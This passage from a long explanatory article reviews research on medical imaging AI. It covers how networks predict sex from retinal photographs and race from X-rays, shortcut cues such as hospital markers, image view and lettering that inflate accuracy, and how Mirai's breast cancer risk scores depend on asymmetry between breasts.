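| Feature of men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | AUC from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branches in the vessels | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| More nodes, where branches meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
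| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| More area covered by vessels, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

All five differences shrank in the retest. A feature passed the third phase only if it showed a fairly large difference in a small sample, and some did so partly by chance. The difference in disc size, for instance, fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. A study that stopped after 100 photographs would have reported that difference as a discovery.

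The darker ring is consistent with the earlier finding that men have less green and blue around the disc. The team had no hypothesis about vessel angles, the feature that both earlier groups had identified.

### Teaching the features to people

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to see these differences. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, a participant saw a man's retina and a woman's side by side and picked the man's. Because the test uses pairs, its scores can be compared directly with a network's AUC. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, which is no better than guessing.

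The participants then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, in which they watched a presentation about the features and practised on 50 pairs, seeing the right answer after each one. When they took the test again, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. The paper compares this to the sexing of day-old chicks, where beginners quickly matched professionals once someone had pointed out the right feature.

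The five features may not account for the whole improvement. All participants had both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If the five features were independent and differed between the sexes as much as in the retest, combining them optimally would give an AUC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower because three of them describe the same tree of vessels, yet the participants scored 66%. They may have judged the features better than the software measured them, or picked up something else from the practice pairs.

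Dieck and colleagues had tried something similar with an online quiz that taught people to look at vessel angles. The 210 participants averaged 54% on the test, and the best scored about 70%. They saw one photograph at a time, which is harder than comparing two. A score of 66% on pairs corresponds to roughly 61% on single photographs, so the later lesson seems to have worked better, though the images and participants differed.

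### How much the five features explain

In an article about the four-phase study, *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute says the model explains the difference. The five features pass the first test of an explanation, because software can measure them and people can learn to see them.

They have not passed the second test, whether changing a feature changes the model's answer as predicted. Delavari and colleagues compared men's eyes with women's, but did not lengthen the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's score moved towards "male". The pictures with added tubes are some evidence that it would, but the program that made them could alter everything else as well. The team has published the network's outputs together with the measurements, so other researchers could check whether the score rises with vessel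 length within each sex, though that would only show a correlation.

The third test is whether the features account for most of the model's accuracy, and for the best models they clearly do not. People who had learned the features still got 34 of 100 pairs wrong, compared with 3 for Google's network. The team points out that people did about as well as its own network, which is consistent with their having learned everything the network had. But equal scores can come from different strategies, and the team's network was weak. Google's was trained on about 540 times as many photographs. With so few examples, the team's network may never have found the fainter regularities that a larger network can use.

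The method can also miss features, because it tests only what people notice in the pictures. The team wrote no hypothesis about the macula apart from its vessels, although other studies had pointed to that region.

### Diabetic eyes and the search since

In 2025, Delavari and colleagues trained networks to tell the sex of people with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Two versions of the network reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. In the team's earlier work on healthy eyes, the maps had looked alike for both sexes.

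They suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, with women at greater risk of swelling in the macula and men at greater risk of abnormal new vessels. This remains a hypothesis because, unlike in 2023, they took no measurements on new eyes. A simpler possibility is that the pattern has little to do with the disease, since Ilanchezian and colleagues found the same split, with "male" evidence at the disc and "female" evidence at the macula, in a study that was not about diabetes.

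Researchers have also continued to measure retinal features by hand. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements of 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. A formula turns the measurements into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), which averages 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women. Its AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.78 from 112 young volunteers six years earlier. The comparison is loose because the ages differ, but nearly fifteen times as many eyes and a few extra measurements brought the formula's performance little closer to that of the networks. The March 2026 paper still describes the features behind the AI's predictions as "elusive".

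Some of the sex difference may come from the size of the eye. An earlier study of the same islanders, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, found that both men and women with more masculine retinas tend to have longer eyes. Networks can estimate an eye's length from a photograph, with an average error of about half a millimetre. But length alone would be a weak guide to sex. Among the young volunteers of 2020, men's eyes were 0.86 millimetres longer on average, so choosing the longer eye would identify the man in about two thirds of man-woman pairs.

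Another candidate is retinal thickness. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner maculas than men, even after adjusting for eye length, but that the density of blood flow there does not differ. A thinner macula might look slightly different in a photograph, which could be part of what BagNet detected in its patches, but the study did not test any model.

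## Telling race from X-rays and scans

Predicting race from medical images is harder to explain than predicting sex from eyes, where an anatomist might at least find a difference between men and women. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. It also notes that people vary more genetically within races than between them. The team trained standard networks to predict race with AUCs above 0.9, although radiologists generally assumed that an X-ray does not reveal it. The team could not find out how the networks did this.

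The result matters because a model built to detect disease might learn to use race as a shortcut, and doctors would have trouble noticing. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes an extreme case in which a model uses race to misclassify every Black patient and a radiologist looking at the same images would be unable to tell.

### Nine collections of images

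Most of the evidence comes from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. Together they hold about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. Six smaller collections contain CT scans of the chest, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. Black patients make up about 5% of CheXpert and 72% of one set of Emory CT scans.

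The labels are the patients' self-reported races. The team included only Asian, Black and White patients. It left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded that category in different ways, and other groups, such as Native Americans, because there were too few.

On held-out X-rays from the same hospital, the networks distinguished one racial group from the others with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. In external validation at another of the three hospitals, the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. (The paper's summary gives 0.91 to 0.99, but the highest figure in its external tests is 0.983.) A network trained on CT scans from a lung-cancer screening trial had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on patients from two other sources. On mammograms from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUC was 0.81.

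An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the score was low because Jabbour's team trained the network on other collections and then adjusted only its final layers.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that three radiologists with over ten years of experience in chest imaging tried to identify the race, sex and age of patients from 480 X-rays, and did worse than a simple classifier trained on a model's feature vectors. But the radiologists had no training for the task, and the retina experiments showed how much a short lesson can help once somebody knows which features to teach.

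### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues first looked for other facts about the patients that might stand in for race. They tested most of these by training a simple model to predict race from that one fact, without the image.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
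| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the image models. A low AUC for a recorded fact is not conclusive, however, since an X-ray shows more about a person's build than body mass index does. So the team also tested image models on patients who were alike in some respect. Within groups of similar body mass index, the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 at Emory. Among MIMIC-CXR patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was between 0.91 and 0.95. The AUC also hardly changed with age or sex. The researchers had thought that the effects of discrimination on health might build up over a lifetime, which would have made race easier to read in older patients.

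Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients. The team cut off the brightest part of the grey scale, where bone shows up, and trained networks on the altered images. The networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.94 on CheXpert. The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

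A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal distributions of disease reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may therefore matter more than the labels suggest. But balancing a collection usually means discarding many images, so the lower score may only reflect a smaller training set.

### Filtered, shrunken and cropped images

The team then damaged the images in various ways to see when the information about race disappeared. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes and shading to fine ones that carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. The team trained new networks on the filtered images.

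With a low-pass filter, performance dropped sharply only once the images were badly blurred. With a high-pass filter, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. The preprint also reports that a network given only a narrow band of fairly fine waves could still tell White patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers instead kept little but the very broadest and very finest waves, the AUC was 0.82.

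Shrinking the images had a more gradual effect. The AUC was at least 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, about 0.91 at 80 by 80 and about 0.79 at 32 by 32. At 4 by 4 pixels, where an X-ray is sixteen grey squares, it was still 0.63 to 0.66.

To find out which parts of the image carry the information, the team divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a 3-by-3 grid. Networks trained with any one square blacked out reached AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from the others. Other networks received only a single square, enlarged to full size. The preprint gives their AUCs:

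| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole. That is a fair summary of the top row but overstates the results for the bottom row. Even so, eight of the nine squares do better than they would if the cues were weak and independent. In the earlier calculation, all such cues together gave an AUC of 0.92, but one ninth of them gave only 0.68.

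If the nine squares carried independent information, and the scores followed bell curves as before, combining them would give an AUC above 0.99. The networks that saw eight squares got about 0.91, so the squares must largely contain the same information, as they would if the cause affected the whole picture. This overlap also explains why blacking out a square makes so little difference.

These networks were trained on the altered images, so their results show what information is available, not what a network trained on whole X-rays uses. A few tests used networks trained on whole images. When the team covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. In the lung tests, the AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 for the full image, 0.85 to 0.87 with only the lungs hidden, and 0.68 to 0.74 with everything except the lungs hidden. The original networks evidently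 used information from outside the lungs, though some of the drop may have occurred because masked X-rays look different from the images the networks were trained on.

### Grey levels and the way the image was taken

Later studies have found two partial explanations that would affect a whole image. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model could predict race from the shades of grey alone, without any anatomical structure. They discarded the arrangement of the pixels and kept only a count of how many had each shade. A model could still predict race from these counts to some extent.

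Grey levels cannot be the whole explanation, and a network may not need them, because networks still did well after a high-pass filter removed the images' overall brightness. The AUC of about 0.65 from the sixteen grey squares gives a rough idea of how much coarse brightness can contribute.

The other explanation is that networks use differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays. Staff usually take the X-ray from behind if the patient can stand. If the patient is too ill to leave bed, they bring a portable machine and take it from the front, which changes the look of the whole image. If racial groups differ in how often they have each kind of X-ray, a network can use the view as a clue to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that such technical factors, including the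 view, contribute a great deal to how networks recognize race.

In *RadDiff* (2026), researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among Asian, Black and White patients, and used software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. After comparing X-rays of White and Asian patients, they attributed the recognition of race largely to causes other than biology. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a comparison, because the network may not have relied on the differences the software described.

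Gichoya and colleagues had reason to doubt that technical factors explain everything, because their networks still recognised race when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital. This limits how much differences between machines and hospitals can explain, but the view can still vary within one hospital, which may X-ray some patients standing and others in bed. None of this work measures how much of the AUC of 0.97 comes from grey levels, how much from the view and how much from other factors. These contributions would overlap, since the view affects the grey levels.

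### From reading race to using it

A network trained to predict race will use any cue that reveals it, but one trained to detect disease benefits from those cues only if race helps to predict the disease labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and fitted a probe to predict race. The probe's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, and the team concluded that diagnostic models are likely to pick up cues to race and use them in their decisions.

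Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues had already reported, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), that diagnostic models more often called sick patients healthy if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), presents models' encoding of race, age and sex as a cause of such unequal performance.

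Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, accept that the errors differ but question this explanation. They argue that detecting race in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it, and that the groups in the test data are not comparable. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are two to five years younger on average than the others, and 38% of their scans show no disease, compared with 29% for White patients. Differences in age and disease rates alone can cause error rates to differ.

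To correct for this, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that the racial groups matched in age and in how common each disease was. The differences in error rates shrank but did not all disappear. Sutariya and Petersen summarise this result more strongly, writing that such disparities tend to disappear after the correction. They also report that Glocker's disease models encoded race about as well as a network trained only on everyday photographs, so training to detect disease had apparently not made the models encode race more strongly.

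In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), the same group found more reason for concern in a general-purpose model trained on chest X-rays, whose feature vectors differed by sex or race in ten of twelve comparisons.

More recent studies have tried to measure directly whether models use information about race. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to six networks and could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. They then subtracted the part of each feature vector that a linear formula could predict from race, and retrained the disease classifiers. The average AUC for disease fell by 0.0015. When they instead subtracted the part predictable from heart failure, which the vectors encoded less well than race, it fell by 0.018.

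Yet the accuracy of these networks differed between racial groups by far more, with an average AUC gap of 0.069 across a larger set of nine networks. If using race caused the gap, networks that depended more on race should have had larger gaps. But one of the two networks that depended on it most had the smallest gap (0.056), while the one that depended on it least had one of the largest (0.083). This is fairly strong evidence against the simple explanation that networks encode race, use it, and therefore treat groups unequally. It is not decisive, because the subtraction removes only what a linear formula can find, and a more flexible probe could still read race from the altered vectors with an AUC of 0.91.

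In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased race, age and sex together from the feature vectors of two networks. In the first network, the difference in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but with only three repetitions the change could be due to chance. In the second, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. The effect was clearer for age. In the first network, the extra underdiagnosis of patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points. These experiments therefore give better evidence that disease models use age than that they use race.

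Another approach is to change a patient's apparent race in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues do this with an image generator in *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026). On the two public X-ray collections, their test detected about 96% of strongly biased models, but it also raised a false alarm for about 15% of the least biased ones. The test assumes that the generator changes only apparent race, which is hard to verify when nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal race.

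### One cutoff for every group

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a model can rank patients equally well in every group and still treat the groups differently. If a model gives everyone in one group a slightly higher score, the AUC within that group does not change, but more of the group's healthy members score above a cutoff that all groups share.

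The team tested 117 models, each a simple classifier for one of 13 findings built on one of nine existing networks. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups within MIMIC-CXR or within CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, however, 107 models had significantly different rates of false alarms, and the median gap between the groups with the most and the fewest was about 12 per 100 healthy X-rays. In CheXpert, 54 models showed a significant difference, and the median gap was 6. The AUC may still have differed between groups, because some groups were small and the test in MIMIC-CXR would typically have missed a gap below about 0.08.

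A model that used race as a shortcut could produce this pattern by adding a fixed amount to one group's scores, but so could a model that responds to age, severity of illness or the view. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same view, 88 of the 117 models still had significantly different false-alarm rates, so age, hospital and view do not fully explain the pattern.

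The pattern also appeared with an untrained network whose weights were random. The final classifier on top of it did learn from X-rays, so this result does not rule out the use of race, but it shows that the difference can arise without a network that has learned to pick out features of race.

### Attempts to remove the signal

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a medical model "colorblind". Images degraded enough to hide race from their networks would also have been useless for diagnosis. The researchers instead recommended checking models for unequal results, and recording patients' race in medical datasets to make those checks possible.

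Sutariya and Petersen tested milder changes. They trained a network to detect disease in 34,400 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using one image per patient, and then fitted a probe for race. The probe's AUC was 0.64, far below the 0.80 to 0.86 in the 2021 preprint. Several of their choices may have lowered the score. They left out side views, randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and built a test set in which each racial group had similar numbers of patients with each disease. They also included Hispanic patients, so the probe had four groups to tell apart.

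The team then retrained the network on images altered in three ways. The table shows average results on CheXpert, a dataset not used in training.

| Training images | AUC for race | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything but the lungs and a margin blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Contrast evened out in small tiles | 0.624 | 0.738 |

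Cropping made race somewhat harder to detect, with almost no harm to diagnosis. Blacking out the surroundings hid race better but harmed diagnosis more. Evening out the contrast had no effect on the detection of race, which suggests that local differences in contrast are not essential to the signal. On new images from MIMIC-CXR, none of the changes had much effect on how detectable race was.

Reducing how strongly a network encodes race did not clearly make its diagnoses fairer. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. Weaker encoding gives a network less opportunity to use race, which helps little if the network was not using it.

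Balancing the training data has also had limited success. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained some networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, the false-alarm rates still differed between categories. They suggest that developers and hospitals check each group's cutoff before retraining a model. Lotter had already reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by setting separate cutoffs for different X-ray views, which does not require giving the model anyone's race.

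Corrections for fairness may need to be repeated in each new place. Yang and colleagues found that models adjusted to be fair on data like their training data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own patients whenever they have enough data.

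## Accurate models that relied on the wrong cues

The networks that predict a patient's sex from retinal images and race from X-rays kept much of their accuracy in new hospitals, although nobody can fully explain how they work. Other models scored just as well in testing, but researchers found that their accuracy depended on a shortcut, such as a metal marker or the make of an X-ray machine.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

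In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from these two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true figure there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89, which is still below 0.931.

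When the team scored the two original hospitals separately, the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network did better on the combined data because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. AUC measures how often a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In nearly three quarters of these pairs in the combined data, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

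The team trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. Its heat maps highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token was not necessary, since an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

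Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks use this information by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was the same in every set, but the difference in rates between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
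| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Each Indiana figure is uncertain on its own, but the networks that gained most in the usual test did worst in Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital an image came from to make their predictions, and did not merely encode it.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

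### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Developers usually test a model on images set aside at random from their own collection. Those images come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on cows in meadows and camels in deserts. The model can pass a test on similar photographs by telling meadows from deserts, but it fails when the cows are in deserts and the camels in meadows.

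Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a small "P" in the corner of the image. The letter appears on 95% of the images of patients with a certain disease and on 5% of the others. A model that predicts the disease whenever the letter is present, and only then, would classify 475 of 500 sick patients and 475 of 500 healthy patients correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. Its AUC would also be 0.95, counting ties as half. At hospital B, where half of the patients in each group have the letter on their images, the same model's accuracy would be 50%.

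Now compare it with a model that uses signs of disease in the lungs and is right 85% of the time at every hospital.

| Test images | Letter model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 95% | 85% |
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 90.5% | 85% |
| A hospital where the letter is right 80% of the time | 80% | 85% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 85% |

A developer who tests at hospital A and keeps the model with the higher score will keep the useless letter model. Training tends to favor it too. Adding a few images from hospital B to the test does not help much, because the letter model stays ahead until they make up more than 22% of the test. A bigger test at hospital A does not help at all. Going from 1,000 images to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.14, but both tests estimate the same misleading 95% accuracy.

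### COVID-19 and the side marker

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noted that many of these teams had taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other people from another. A network could then use any systematic difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

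Researchers rebuilt a COVID-19 training set from 112,120 NIH X-rays and 408 images from a public COVID-19 collection, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and trained a network on it. The network's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing.

The researchers expected better results from training on the Spanish X-rays, because patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested that network on the other collection. One reason may be that staff had taken 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 X-rays from the front of the patient, but only about 5% of the others (DeGrave, 2024, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*). DeGrave also reports a similar drop for nine other network designs, including some built specifically for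 COVID-19.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited the X-rays to test whether the network used these features. When they swapped the side markers of a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the network's scores shifted in the predicted direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the score for COVID-19, so the network was evidently using the patient's position.

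The drop remained when the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the "COVID-19" label might have meant different things in the two collections, which could have explained the drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs.

### Beer and refried beans

A team at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, chose tasks that should be impossible. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) describes how the researchers trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 people to predict who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, too high to be chance.

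The X-rays came from five clinics. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already shown that a network could identify the clinic with over 95% accuracy, and that the clinics' patients differed. If people near one clinic eat fewer refried beans, recognising the clinic helps to predict who avoids the beans. Sex may explain some of the beer result, since men tend to drink more beer and have larger knees.

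The cues were hard to remove. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that when the researchers blocked one cue, the network learned another it had not used before. It could even learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken.

A link between knees and refried beans is implausible enough to reject without an external test. But if the same network had predicted something plausible, such as which patients would later have knee pain, an AUC of 0.73 might have looked like a modest discovery.

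### Shortcuts inherited from pretrained models

When developers add a small classifier to a pretrained network, the classifier can inherit the network's shortcuts, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

They trained a COVID-19 classifier on feature vectors from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. Like DeGrave and colleagues, they combined NIH X-rays with the public COVID-19 collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the public collection was 75.2%. There it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 images from patients without COVID-19 (40%), a sample so small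 that the exact rate is uncertain.

The team then calculated which parts of two X-rays made their feature vectors similar. When both patients had COVID-19, the similarity came from lettering on both images. PubMedCLIP produced this similarity before anyone added a classifier, so other classifiers built on it could pick up the same cue.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the images. Lettering often helps to match a picture with its caption, so training a network to match them encourages it to rely on lettering. CLIP, a general-purpose network trained in the same way, had the same weakness. When the researchers put a logo on every picture in a test on types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. It returned to 85.0% after they removed the internal features that responded most to text. Repairing the shared network in this way can benefit every classifier that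 uses it.

The team also studied a simple program that finds faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of flawless ones. Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs raised the share of defects the program missed from 4% to 26%, because it had relied partly on fine pixel noise that the better method smoothed away.

### Mutations in cancer slides

Doctors who treat lung cancer often need to know which mutation drives a tumour, but the laboratory tests are slow and expensive. Published studies had claimed that neural networks could identify mutations from ordinary microscope slides, which pathologists cannot do by eye. *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*, from the Carney Institute for Brain Science, describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University examined the claim.

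The group used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours and tested each cluster for mutations in a gene called KRAS. This gave them a test result for each cluster, whereas earlier studies had only one for the whole slide. Their network was usually right about a slide but often wrong about which cells had the mutation. According to the institute, it relied on signs of inflammation, which are only weakly linked to the mutation and have many other causes. The group had trained its own network, so this is indirect evidence about the networks in earlier studies.

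In 2026, a larger study by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined networks that predict biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that guide treatment. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026).

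Biomarkers tend to occur together, so a network can appear to detect one when it is detecting another. Suppose that mutation A leaves no visible trace, while mutation B changes the look of the tissue. If 80% of tumours with A also have B, and only 20% of tumours without A do, a network that detects B will be right about A 80% of the time. But it will be wrong about every tumour that has only one of the two. Dawood and colleagues found such dependence between biomarkers in the training data, and the networks' accuracy on one biomarker varied substantially with the status of others.

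### Cues that work in every hospital

External validation can rule out many of these shortcuts. The networks that predict race from chest X-rays did well at other hospitals, so a cue found only at the training hospital, such as its own style of side marker, cannot explain most of their accuracy. The evidence for models that predict mutations is weaker and varies by cancer. *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports AUCs just above 0.70 in external validation. For colorectal cancer, the review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes models that predicted KRAS mutations less accurately at a hospital in Seoul.

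Many products have lacked even this evidence. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 151 imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021. Only 34% had validation from several institutions, with those institutions named.

A model can pass an external test and still rely on the wrong cue, because hospitals share many practices. If a third hospital also used portable machines for its sickest patients, the letter model could score 95% there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may score well at every hospital, but it would miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

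DeGrave and colleagues found evidence of this in their own external test. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and the difference in positioning between people with and without COVID-19 was present. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the network's performance. Biomarkers that occur together for biological reasons may do so in every hospital, so the pancreatic result does not show that the network detects the mutations themselves.

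One way to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue is to compare only patients for whom that cue is the same. Among patients whose X-rays all have the letter "P", the letter model gives everyone the same score, so its AUC drops to 0.5. For the same reason, the pneumonia network's AUC fell when Zech and colleagues scored each hospital separately. But this test works only for cues that someone has thought of and recorded, and the Mount Sinai researchers had not known about the reversed colours.

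## Products in use: mammogram risk scores, face matching and driving

Hospitals, police forces and car owners already use vision systems whose strategies nobody can fully describe, and companies tend not to share the weights and training images of these products.

### A risk score from a normal mammogram

Most AI for mammograms looks for cancer that is already there and marks the spot, so a radiologist can check its answer. Risk models take a mammogram on which nobody has found cancer and estimate the woman's chance of developing it in the next few years, without marking a spot for the radiologist to check.

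Mirai is a research model whose makers have published its code. They trained it on the screening mammograms of 56,786 patients and later tested it on 62,185 patients at seven hospitals on three continents. One network extracts features from each of the four standard pictures, two of each breast from different angles. A second network combines these features into five scores, for the risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Mirai does better than the older risk formulas based on facts such as age and family history. But "no one knew how it made its decisions," the computer scientist Jon Donnelly said in ecancer's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*.

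Donnelly's team noticed that Mirai rated every woman as low-risk when they ran it on public collections that had pictures of only one breast per woman. Mirai needs both, so they had used a mirror image for the missing breast. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) then tested complete sets of pictures, replacing one breast with a reflection of the other. Mirai again gave low scores, even to women with lesions that called for action. It evidently needs a difference between the breasts to give a high score, which is evidence that it uses asymmetry and doesn't just encode it. However, a perfectly symmetrical pair of breasts is unlike anything in the training data, so the test cannot show how much weight Mirai gives to ordinary differences.

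To measure that, the team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first network but replaces the second with a comparison that people can follow. For each of the two angles, it lays the features of the left breast over those of the right, calculates how much they differ at each place and keeps the largest difference. The risk score is the average of these two differences. The model can also draw a box around the tissue that produced the score.

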